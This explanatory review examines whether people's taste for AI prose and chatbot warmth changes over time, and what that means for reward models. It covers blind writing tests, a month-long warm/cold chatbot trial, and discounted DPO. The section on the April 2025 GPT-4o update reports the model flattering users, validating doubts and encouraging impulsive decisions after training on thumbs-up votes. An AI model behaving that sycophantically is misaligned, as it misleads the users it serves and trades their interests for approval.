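| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The shares for prompted AI were converted from odds ratios. When trained writers judged quality in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, they chose the human excerpt nearly three times as often as the AI excerpt. The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.13 and describes it as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing, but this ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which counts the same advantage twice.

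Trained writers clearly rejected the prompted AI prose, while general readers on average thought it slightly better written than the human prose. But general readers hardly agreed with one another about particular pairs. Their agreement on quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Clichés explain a small part of the trained writers' dislike of prompted AI excerpts. Pangram, an automatic detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like Pangram rated a prompted excerpt, the less often trained writers chose it. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of this relationship. Adding two other measured features of style raised that to 25.4%, leaving about three-quarters due to something else. After fine-tuning, the part due to clichés fell to 1.3%, statistically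 indistinguishable from zero. General readers did not penalize machine-like excerpts.

Trained writers learn to avoid clichés, so they might have rejected the same prose in 2020, before they had met a chatbot. The detection scores came from software, so the study did not measure whether readers recognized AI text. The fine-tuned excerpts covered only 30 of the 50 authors and one of the three models, so some of the improvement may come from the choice of authors and model.

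A company that hired trained writers to compare these excerpts would train its reward model to avoid ordinary AI prose, while one that hired general readers would train its model to favor it slightly. If a company switched from one group to the other, its data could appear to show a large change in taste when only the mix of raters had changed.

Blind tests with other texts give mixed results. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a March 2026 New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages and 54% preferred the AI text. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compared five collections of stories. Readers favored AI in 57.59% of choices in one collection, but in another the AI texts had little in common with the human ones. The paper attributes the conflicting verdicts partly to the texts and partly to readers looking for different things.

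### Other evidence that people favor AI prose

The Czech speakers also found the AI text easier to read about 70% of the time. Many assumed that the more readable text was the human one, which helps explain their wrong guesses. Feedback weakened this assumption, but the people who received it found AI text more readable as often as those who didn't.

Because participants were randomly assigned to receive feedback, this result helps test whether recognizing AI text lowers people's opinion of it. The training improved recognition without measurably reducing the appeal of the AI text. But it lasted only one session, and participants judged each text's readability before guessing its author. Readability is also an incomplete measure of appeal, since people can find a text easy to read but dull.

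People often prefer AI prose even to express their own opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph about each of three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the person's numerical rating of the proposal, bullet points or full paragraph. Participants could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time.

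Participants preferred the AI version in 63.0% of 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so they are unlikely to have chosen the AI version to save effort. They knew which version came from AI, but any objection to AI authorship was too weak to outweigh the appeal of the text. Separate readers, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale.

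The participants' stated objections were a poor guide to their choices. AI made their political views seem more extreme, which most said they did not want. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warning people about such effects did not reliably change how often they chose the AI version. In another follow-up, Röttger and colleagues used reward models to select AI drafts that stayed closer to the person's own position. This cut the exaggeration by about half, but people preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. People liked that AI made them seem clearer and more confident, and selecting drafts this way weakened those effects too.

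A person who complains about AI writing may therefore still choose it when the alternative seems less clear or confident. But these participants were choosing a paragraph to explain their views to someone else, and they might judge a chatbot's answer to their own question differently.

### What a single session cannot show

The experiments compare people with different amounts of experience, but these people may differ for reasons other than experience. Suppose half of all new chatbot users dislike AI phrasing, and half of those who dislike it stop using chatbots within a year. Only a third of the remaining users would dislike it. A researcher who compared them with new users might conclude that experience had made people like AI phrasing more, although nobody's taste had changed. The bias could also go in the opposite direction if people who are more sensitive to style are more likely to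 take jobs editing AI text.

A single session, like an arena vote, gives people little chance to tire of a phrase. Only studies lasting weeks or longer could detect this kind of change.

A limited search of preprints found no study that repeated the same blind comparison with new samples of readers in different years. The writing-assistance study came closest. People preferred the AI version in 63.0% of cases in June and July 2025, and a new sample preferred it in 57.8% of cases in November and December.

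This is weak evidence of a decline. The later figure covers only the writers who saw no warning, one of four groups in the follow-up. If the groups were equal in size, that figure is based on about 500 choices, and chance could produce a gap of about 5 points. Writers in a third sample, in December 2025 and January 2026, preferred the AI version in 58.9% of cases, but they gave the AI only bullet points. The participants also wrote new paragraphs each time, knew which version came from AI, and made their choices only a few months apart.

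In Röttger and colleagues' study, 1,469 readers also took part in both summer 2025 and the following winter. They rated different paragraphs each time, so their ratings can't show whether they would have judged the same text differently the second time.

The excerpts that imitate famous authors would suit a proper repeat. In the original study, 19 general readers judged the quality of each of the 150 pairs with prompted AI, making 2,850 judgements. With a new sample of the same size, researchers could detect a fall in the share of judgements favouring AI from 57% to about 53%, though the fall would have to be somewhat larger if each reader tends to favour the same side. They could also ask the new readers how they use chatbots and, after all the choices, which excerpts they thought came from AI. If the share favouring AI had fallen mainly among readers who could recognize AI text, a backlash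 would be a more plausible explanation than a general change in literary taste.

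## Following the same people for weeks: novelty, habit and noise

Repeating the excerpt experiment with new readers would show only whether the average verdict had changed. To learn whether individuals change their minds, researchers have to question the same people more than once. The largest such trial with chatbots followed about 2,000 people for four weeks in 2025. Over the month, people who talked to a warm chatbot every weekday found it slightly less engaging, while people who talked to a cold one found it slightly more engaging.

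The trial is good evidence that the initial appeal of warmth partly fades. It is much weaker evidence that people would reverse the choices recorded in preference data, because participants rated their own conversations with a single chatbot and never chose between saved answers. Any such reversal would also have to be distinguished from ordinary inconsistency in people's choices.

### How much disagreement is noise

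Even a low rate of accidental slips produces a lot of retest noise. Suppose a person has a settled preference in every pair of answers but picks the wrong one by accident with probability e. Two sittings disagree when exactly one of the two picks is a slip:

d = 2e(1 - e)

An error rate e of only about 5% per sitting is enough to make about 10% of verdicts differ between sittings. A researcher who sees that much change may therefore be studying people whose tastes are perfectly stable.

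Lasting change adds to this. If a share c of the preferences really reverses between the sittings, the total disagreement is

D = d + c(1 - 2d)

Suppose people disagree with their earlier choices on 10% of pairs after a week, too soon for their tastes to have changed, and on 14% after three months. Then c, the share of preferences that have reversed, is 0.04/0.80, or about 5%. If slips were the only cause, the disagreement rate would have stayed at 10% however long the gap.

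The direction of the changes gives a second check. If slips are equally common at both sittings, they produce as many switches from the longer answer to the shorter one as the other way round. Among 1,000 repeated verdicts with 10% noise, about 50 should switch each way. If 90 switch toward the shorter answer and 50 toward the longer one, the difference of 40 is a net shift of 4 percentage points. This check misses changes that cancel out, such as when as many people come to like long answers as come to dislike them.

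People's tastes can appear to have changed for good only because they have forgotten their earlier verdicts. If people remember and repeat 30% of their verdicts after a day but none after three months, the share of verdicts they reverse rises from 7% to 10% even though their tastes stay the same. Moods can have a similar effect, because someone who is tired all evening will judge consistently that evening but differently the next day, once rested. A panel study therefore needs at least three sittings, with the first two far enough apart for people to forget the pairs of answers.

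### Kidney choices over two weeks

*Moral Change or Noise?* is the most detailed attempt to make this separation with data of the kind developers use to train reward models. The researchers asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, life years to be gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. People completed up to five sessions of 60 choices each, up to three days apart.

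Six of the comparisons came back twice in every session. In two of them, seven of the eight features favored the same patient. In another two, each patient had the advantage on two features and the rest were equal. In the last two, each patient had the advantage on four. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients each time so that people would not recognize the repeats.

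Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 of those gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. The results cover the 404, who may be more conscientious than the people who dropped out.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. The paper's formula counts departures from the answer a person gave most often, although the paper describes the result as how often people changed their response. The rate is therefore closer to e than to the disagreement between two sittings. If the departures were independent slips, rates of 6% and 20% would make two sittings disagree about 11% and 32% of the time. The measure also understates inconsistency when a comparison is repeated only a few times. Someone who tossed a coin for all six showings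 of a comparison in three sessions would depart from their majority answer only about 34% of the time.

People were less consistent when two options were nearly equal by their own standards, when they weighed many features, and when they took longer to decide. The researchers take these links as evidence that the instability was more than random noise. But the Bradley–Terry formula also predicts the most random switching when two options have nearly equal scores, so ordinary noise would also produce a link with difficulty.

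The test for lasting change is more informative. For each participant, the researchers fitted a separate model to the 60 choices from each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Two models from the same person agreed less often when the sessions were further apart. The correlation was only -0.12, but there were enough pairs of sessions to show that it was clearly different from zero. Fitting eight weights to 60 choices leaves a lot of error in each model, but that error should be about as large whether the sessions are two or ten days apart.

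The researchers split the participants at the median by both the consistency of their repeated answers and the agreement between their session models. On these measures, 147 people were stable on both and 153 were unstable on both. Those with consistent answers tended to simplify over the sessions, relying more on the feature that mattered most to them. Those who were unstable on both kept using many features and changed how much weight they gave each one. But the researchers' running total of these changes can only rise, so its growth doesn't show that people were moving toward a new view.

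### How the predictive models aged

The researchers then trained models to predict people's choices, as a developer would. Individual Bradley–Terry models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. Much of this gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time on a given comparison, even a perfect model of their preferences will mispredict about 20% of those choices.

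Noise alone would cause frequent errors, but their rate would stay constant over time. The researchers therefore trained a model on one session and measured its errors in later sessions, ten choices at a time. Among participants who were unstable on both measures, errors rose significantly as the training data got older for models trained on the first, third or fourth session. The rise was just short of significant for the second session. The other participants showed smaller increases.

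A lasting change in how people decide would produce this result, but so would growing carelessness. Someone who clicks faster and thinks less with each session becomes harder to predict even if their considered view stays the same. Training a model on the last session instead, and testing it on earlier ones, would help distinguish the two explanations. A lasting change should produce more errors the further back the model is tested, while fewer errors further back would make carelessness the better explanation.

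The paper offers two explanations for why some people simplified their decisions. They may have been tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide to what they think. Or they may have had no settled view until they had worked through enough cases, in which case their later answers are the better guide. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

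Some of this should apply to chatbot answers. Raters who compare two long answers also weigh several features at once, so they are likely to be least consistent when they like both about equally, and they may simplify as they gain practice, for instance by checking accuracy first and ignoring tone. The percentages don't transfer, because the participants were laypeople judging an unfamiliar moral question from a list of eight facts, while most chatbot users judge texts on subjects they chose. The participants also had no reason to encounter kidney allocation decisions between sessions, whereas chatbot users see the same headings, compliments and word choices every day, and that repeated contact could change what they like.

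Reward models are usually trained on pooled choices from many raters. The researchers also trained GPT-2 this way, on half of everyone's choices. It made more errors than the individual models for every group, but its errors differed less between stable and unstable participants, by 5 points compared with 16 for the individual models. When one rater comes to care more about a feature and another less, the pooled data can stay the same, so a model trained on it would become outdated more slowly than a model of either person.

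### Why liking can rise before it falls

Repeated contact with something can make people like it more or tire of it. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc described the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like unfamiliar words, symbols or faces more after seeing them several times. With many repetitions, liking can fall again. Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1970 that two processes affect liking: people quickly become comfortable with something new, and they slowly grow bored with it.

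Suppose comfort adds 3 points to a person's rating of a chatbot after the first session, 2 after the second, 1 after the third and nothing afterwards, while boredom subtracts half a point every session. The rating rises by 4.5 points over three sessions, then falls back to its starting level by the twelfth. A researcher who stopped after three sessions would report that the person liked the chatbot more, and one who compared only the starting rating with the rating after the twelfth session would report no change.

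Habituation is psychologists' term for a response that weakens with repetition. The response usually recovers after a break, so a person who is tired of being praised by a chatbot may enjoy it again after a month away, whereas a lasting change of taste would persist after the break. A novelty effect is a response to something because it is new. It also fades with use, but it applies to the whole experience of having a chatbot, so it should fade about equally for a warm chatbot and a cold one.

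Psychologists who study addiction separate "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but people sometimes keep wanting an experience that they like less and less. A user who protests when a chatbot disappears may therefore have been enjoying it less than at first.

### Early studies with Mitsuku and Replika

In an early panel study, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University had 118 people, mostly students, talk every other day for three weeks to Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot from before ChatGPT. Participants rated features such as empathy, intimacy and the quality of the exchange after each of the seven conversations, and the ratings fell from one conversation to the next. The novelty wore off after the first conversation, and people then found Mitsuku predictable and less enjoyable.

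*A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* found a different pattern with Replika, an AI companion app. In interviews with 25 people over 12 weeks, relationships formed gradually and varied a lot between people. One reason seemed to be that Replika supported many kinds of interaction. The contrast with Mitsuku suggests that boredom depends on how repetitive a chatbot is. However, the two studies followed different people in different ways, and interviews with 25 people can't establish a typical rate of change.

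Neither study had a comparison group without a chatbot, so a fall in ratings could mean that people were tired of the study itself. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included such a group, randomly assigning 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The four surveys focused on loneliness, social health and how human the chatbot seemed, and three weeks with Replika had no significant overall effect on social health. The design would suit a study of taste because it could separate boredom with a daily paid task, which should appear in both groups, from boredom with a chatbot's style, which should appear only in the Replika group.

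People also write less to a chatbot over time. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) tested a companion agent for 14 days. People's narrations got about 3.4% shorter each day, a rate that would make them more than a third shorter by the last day. The number of characters per turn fell by about 4.3% a day, but the number of turns in a conversation hardly fell. People may have been losing interest, or they may have learned how little they needed to write to get a useful reply.

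### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

The trial with about 2,000 people measured liking and attachment separately. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. They used a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Adding the vector at full strength made the model joke, express feelings and claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Users could not easily undo this by asking for a different tone, as they could with an ordinary instruction to the model.

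Of 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 stayed to the end. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version, with or without memory of earlier conversations, and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation. Dropout did not differ between the groups, so bored users leaving is unlikely to explain the results.

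People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or a little under one point a week, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people rating the cold versions higher over time, which looks more like the mere-exposure effect than like boredom.

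Kirk and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings over time, so a rise in the first few days followed by a fall would not show in these figures. If the trend continued at the same rate, the lead would disappear after about 12 more sessions, but the change could just as well level off before then.

The warm versions had no clear advantage in helpfulness ratings on average, and their standing relative to the other versions did not change over the month. In *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people through repeated sessions with personalized and ordinary chatbots, perceived usefulness rose slightly, as did people's willingness to follow the chatbot's advice. Personalization did not make usefulness rise faster. Both trials suggest that a few weeks of use do not lower people's opinion of a chatbot's practical value, and that the decline is in how much they enjoy a friendly manner.

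The most popular warmth setting was about half strength, and people liked the full-strength version less. Kirk and colleagues placed the typical chatbot released in 2025 at 0.28 on the same scale, fairly close to the most popular setting.

Topics had a similar effect to warmth. At the first session, people who discussed emotional subjects rated their chatbot 3.9 points more likeable than people who debated politics, and the difference shrank by about 0.2 points a session. The average rating across all conversations could therefore fall because certain subjects had lost their appeal. Random assignment kept the mix of topics the same for the warm and cold versions, so topics can't explain why the gap between those versions narrowed.

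Kirk and colleagues conclude that the kind of short-term preferences developers train on overstate how much people approve of warmth in the long term. The trial supports this for engagement ratings, but the warm versions were still ahead after a month. People comparing the two styles might therefore have preferred the warm one on the last day as well as the first, but by a smaller margin.

The ratings could also have converged without any change of taste. Each person knew only one version, and people tend to judge things against what they are used to, as adaptation-level theory predicts. After four weeks with a formal chatbot, a rating of 60 might mean "fairly engaging for this one". Returning voters on Chatbot Arena, who became quicker to reject both answers, could likewise have been using a new scale. Kirk and colleagues could have tested this by having everyone compare the same saved pairs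 of warm and cold answers at the start and the end. If the choices had stayed the same while the ratings converged, people would have changed how they used the scale but not their taste for warmth.

### Liking less and wanting more

Once a week, Kirk and colleagues also asked about attachment. Their main measure was how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over.

| Measure, 0–100 | Warm versions compared with cold, month's average | Course over the month |
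|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 points higher | Lead shrank from 11 to 4 points |
| Helpful | No clear difference | Difference stayed stable |
| Felt understood and connected | 10.3 points higher | Fell 1.7 points a week across all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Sad that the conversations had ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose 1.9 points a week across all versions, faster for warmer ones |

People who talked to a warm chatbot found it less engaging and felt less understood by it over time, but they grew sadder about stopping. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may have been more a reaction to the ending than a steady growth of attachment.

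Kirk and colleagues also gave people a chance to act on their attachment. At the end of the trial, participants could finish at once or spend unpaid extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of a separate group of people who had talked to a chatbot only once. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, and people may say goodbye out of politeness.

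People changed in very different ways. Liking for the chatbot and sadness about stopping both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. For 13.8%, liking rose and sadness fell. The remaining 23.0% liked the chatbot less over time but were sadder to stop. Across all versions of the chatbot, from cold to warm, liking rose for 59% of people and fell for 41%. Kirk and colleagues counted even a tiny slope as a rise or fall, so chance probably placed many people in the wrong group. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most people simply tire of a chatbot within a month.

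The trial can't show which part of warmth lost its appeal. As Kirk and colleagues turned up the steering vector, the model also became much more likely to agree with users and flatter them. On tests of this tendency, it scored 37% at the coldest setting and 89% at the warmest, both outside the range used in the trial. People might have enjoyed the jokes as much as ever but grown tired of the agreement.

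### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

First impressions also misled OpenAI. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's release notes promised that the model would be better at guiding conversations "toward productive outcomes", but it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday the company responded by changing the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

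OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

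Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which some people get the new version and others the old. The company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they used the model. The results suggested that these users liked the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' verdicts and released it.

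The timing of this episode doesn't fit the idea that people tired of flattery. OpenAI decided that something was wrong about two days after the full release, whereas the warm chatbots lost part of their appeal over a month. Other explanations fit better. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so rare but alarming answers that a small test would miss could quickly become public. An average can also hide a strongly dissatisfied minority. If 60% of testers slightly preferred the update and 5% found it disturbing, the update would still win the comparison.

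OpenAI did not publish the testers' ratings or say how long the test lasted, so outsiders cannot check whether the same people changed their minds. The episode shows that approval of single answers can be a poor guide to how people will judge a chatbot's overall behavior, but users' tastes might not have changed at all after the release.

### The return of GPT-4o in August 2025

Four months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users objected to losing GPT-4o. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, reported the next day that its loss was the biggest single complaint in a Reddit discussion between users and OpenAI's staff. According to a statement Willison (2025) reproduced the same day, Plus subscribers could keep using the model while OpenAI watched how much they used it.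 Within days, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, the company had restored it to the standard menu for every paying customer, and Altman had promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

GPT-4o had been available since May 2024. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers preferred its "conversational style and warmth" and needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. For these people, familiarity seems to have preserved or strengthened the style's appeal. If long exposure simply made people tired of a chatbot's style, regular users should have been among the first to welcome a replacement.

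However, the protest was not a clean comparison of the two models. OpenAI said in August that a fault in the system that chose between versions of GPT-5 had made the model seem "way dumber" on the first day. People had also lost a tool without warning, and many would object to that even if they thought the new one was equally good. In the month-long trial, sadness rose most when people were about to lose their chatbot, although those with warm versions were finding them less engaging. Some of GPT-4o's defenders may similarly have wanted it back even though they enjoyed it less than before.

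Not all users shared this attachment to GPT-4o. TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* reported that Altman promised a warmer GPT-5 that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". By January 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o on a given day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could mean about 100,000 people. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February.

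That 0.1% share understates how many people would have chosen the model if they could, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in twenty was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Paying customers also had to select the older model themselves, and some who preferred its style may have chosen newer models for their added abilities. But people who cared enough to keep selecting the older model for months are a poor guide to the average user's taste.

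GPT-4o's style had also changed while people were getting used to it. OpenAI counted five major updates to its personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and early May 2025. The January 2025 update made it use more emoji, and in March OpenAI said the model was using fewer. A user who in August asked for GPT-4o to be brought back could have been attached to its latest style, to traits that had lasted through all the updates, or to the memory of an earlier version. A blind comparison of saved answers from dated versions of GPT-4o could help to distinguish these possibilities.

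## How long a reward model stays valid

A developer who trained a reward model in 2024 and still uses it in 2026 assumes that people would make the same choices today. If people have only become harder to please, a reward model trained on paired comparisons is as good as before, but one trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes may be badly wrong. If people's tastes have changed, both models are wrong, and the damage grows the more the developer trains a chatbot to score well on either one.

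Tastes in answer length, the best-measured feature, seem to have changed slowly enough for a reward model to stay valid for at least a year or two. Direct tests of old reward models on new choices are rare, and the one Meta has reported involved too many other changes to settle the question.

### A higher standard cancels out in paired comparisons

Let r_A and r_B be the scores of two answers, and let k be the amount by which a person's standard has risen. If the person judges each answer by how far it exceeds the standard, both answers lose k:

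(r_A - k) - (r_B - k) = r_A - r_B

If the scores of answers A and B rise by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only this difference, so A wins as often as before, and a reward model trained on the new choices would learn the same differences as the old one. This holds even if the rise varies between people and prompts, because in each comparison the same person judges both answers to the same prompt.

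The change doesn't cancel out if it affects one answer more than the other. Suppose each error that a reader notices lowers an answer's score by 1 point, and that A has one error and B has three. Readers who notice half of all errors see an average difference of 1 point, so A wins 73% of the time. If they start to notice every error, the difference grows to 2 points and A wins 88% of the time. The old reward model would still score A higher, but its penalty for errors would be too small.

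The rising standard that Chen and colleagues measured on Chatbot Arena may combine a higher threshold with closer reading. A higher threshold cancels out when people compare two answers, but closer reading can change which one they prefer, as a change of taste would. Some of the rise may therefore matter for a reward model trained on such comparisons, although the stronger model's steady share of wins in 2024 suggests that this part was small on average.

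### Thumbs-up votes change their meaning

Nothing cancels when a person judges one answer alone. If u is the quality of an answer and k is the standard, a simple model of the vote is:

P(thumbs-up) = 1/(1 + exp(-(u - k)))

An answer of quality 1 gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time when the standard is 0 and 55% of the time when it is 0.8. As the standard rises, the same label therefore indicates a better answer than it did before.

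A rising standard can make a reward model rank chatbots in the wrong order. For example, if people judged an old chatbot's answers of quality 1 when their standard was 0, and a new chatbot's answers of quality 1.5 after the standard had risen to 0.8, the old chatbot would get a thumbs-up 73% of the time and the new one 67%. A model trained on all the votes without their dates would predict more approval for the old chatbot's style, even though people who saw both answers side by side would choose the new one 62% of the time.

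Chen and colleagues conclude that such labels "carry a time stamp", but they don't think mixing old and new labels is always harmful. A developer who wants to know whether users are satisfied now should let the standard change over time, while one who wants a fixed target for training should correct for that change.

Several training methods use these labels. Lambert names Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) as the method for training a chatbot on single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI added a reward based on such votes to the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained models to predict users' reactions to answers from its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tried five signals, including "love" reactions and written complaints, and kept only the thumbs-up and whether the user replied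 within ten minutes.

Meta used these two signals only to help select training examples, and its main reward came from paired comparisons. Lambert says almost everyone trains on paired comparisons and treats ratings as secondary. Rising standards are therefore a limited threat to current reward models, but a bigger one to developers who watch thumbs-down rates for signs of a bad release.

A fixed score threshold can bring the problem back even with paired training. In rejection sampling, a developer generates several answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and trains the chatbot on the best one if its score exceeds a threshold. Paired training doesn't fix a zero point for these scores, so a retrained reward model might give every answer 2 points more. A threshold of 3 would then admit answers that the old model scored just above 1. The developer can avoid this by saving a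 reference answer for each prompt and requiring new answers to beat it by a set margin.

### An outdated weight does most damage under optimization

Suppose a reward model adds 0.25 to an answer's score for each standard deviation of extra length, a figure close to LMArena's estimates. Since the model was trained, people have come to care less about length, and the true figure is now 0.10.

If the developer tests the model on comparisons held back from the original data, accuracy doesn't fall, because those choices are as old as the model. On new choices, it falls only slightly. Suppose the difference in length between the two answers in a pair follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the difference in everything else follows one with a standard deviation of 1 point. The old model then scores the less popular answer higher in about 5% of pairs. People are almost evenly split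 on these pairs, so accuracy drops by only about 0.6 percentage points, from just under 68%. A model with the correct new weight would be only 0.2 points more accurate than the old one. A developer would need more than 50,000 comparisons at each date to clearly distinguish the drop from chance.

Training a chatbot against the reward model has a much larger effect. If the chatbot's answers become three standard deviations longer, the extra length adds 0.75 points to their score under the reward model but 0.30 under people's preferences. The developer expects people to prefer the new answers to the old ones 68% of the time, but they do so 57% of the time.

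The result is worse if longer answers are also less direct. Suppose each extra standard deviation of length takes 0.15 points off an answer for being less direct, and the reward model scores this part correctly. Its score still rises by a net 0.10 for each standard deviation, so training keeps making the answers longer. For people, each one is now a net loss of 0.05. After three, the reward model's score has risen by 0.30, but people choose the new answer only 46% of the time.

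Accuracy understates this damage because the answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways, and length seldom decides which one people prefer. The longer answer is also sometimes better and sometimes worse, so giving length too much weight changes few predictions. But during training, a chatbot moves steadily toward whatever the reward model overvalues, and the error grows with every step. Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since developers want a good chatbot and accuracy measures only how well the model predicts choices.

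A more informative test is to train chatbots against a reward model and ask people to judge the results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) did this in Chatbot Arena, where its trained chatbots received 12,190 blind votes over six days in September 2024, about 190 for each pair of models. With 190 decisive votes, a win rate has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the votes on a single pair would probably be enough to distinguish 68% from 57%. Its purpose was to find which ways of evaluating reward models predict the quality of the resulting chatbot, but a developer could use the same design to test a two-year-old reward model for drift.

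LMArena's length coefficient gives a rough idea of how soon such a gap could open. It fell by 0.011 in the eight months to April 2025. At that pace, a fall from 0.25 to 0.10 would take about nine years. If the real fall was 0.03 but was partly hidden by overlapping votes, it would take a little over three years. Other tastes may change much faster. In the month-long trial with warm and cold chatbots, the warm ones' lead in engagement ratings shrank by more than half, though people rated their own conversations rather than choosing between answers.

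### Giving older comparisons less weight

A developer who suspects drift can give recent comparisons more weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) adds this weighting to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO gives each answer an implied score based on how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it since this training began, and fits these scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.

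Their version, non-stationary DPO, begins with a Bradley–Terry model in which scores depend on the date t:

P(A beats B at time t) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A(t) - r_B(t))))

Estimating separate scores for every date would require far more data than developers have. Son and colleagues estimate only the current scores, and multiply the training penalty for each comparison by a discount:

weight = γ^age

Here age is the number of periods between a comparison and the newest one, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a comparison 20 periods old has a weight of 0.36 and one 60 periods old has a weight of 0.05. With γ at 1, every comparison counts equally and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

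Discounting older comparisons makes an estimate more up to date but also more uncertain. Suppose the true weight of length was 0.25 for the first 80 of 100 periods and 0.10 for the last 20. Counting all comparisons equally gives an estimate of about 0.22, while a discount of 0.95 per period gives about 0.15, much closer to the current value. But the discounted data are only as informative as about 39 periods at full weight, so the standard error is about 60% larger. If tastes had stayed the same, discounting would have added this uncertainty without making the estimate any more up to date.

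Son and colleagues analyze the trade-off mathematically for a simplified kind of chatbot. They divide the error into a part that comes from having too little data and a part that comes from tastes having moved. In their main result the discount is:

γ = 1 - √(B/(d × T))

The more tastes could have changed in total, the faster old comparisons lose weight. The analysis treats this maximum change as known, but no developer has a good estimate of it. When tastes drift, halving the guaranteed limit on the error takes about sixteen times as many comparisons for a given maximum change, whereas standard methods need four times as many when tastes are fixed.

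Son and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on data in which they had created the drift themselves. In one test, they used two reward models to label 10,000 comparisons, one for the early periods and the other for the later ones. In another, survey answers from the United States gradually gave way to answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil. In a third, the labels shifted from favoring helpful answers to favoring safe ones.

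Discounting older comparisons helped when the change was large. In the survey test, non-stationary DPO predicted more than 60% of the final choices, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. When the labels changed late and the preferred answer switched in most comparisons, the advantage reached about 20 percentage points. Telling the chatbot the date of each comparison, without discounting any, made little difference.

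However, these changes were extreme. In the test with two reward models, the methods performed about equally well when the labels differed on 70% of comparisons or fewer. In the length example above, the majority's favorite changes in only about 5% of pairs. Discounting might therefore not visibly affect the accuracy of a model trained on real preference data, even if those data contain some drift.

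In the test that moved from helpfulness to safety, the researchers also set γ with a formula that uses the date of the change, which a developer would not know. They report that discounting did no harm when there was no drift, but the relevant test set had only 500 comparisons, too few to detect a drop of 2 or 3 points. The experiments are good evidence that discounting works against strong drift, but not that such drift exists, because nobody in them changed their mind.

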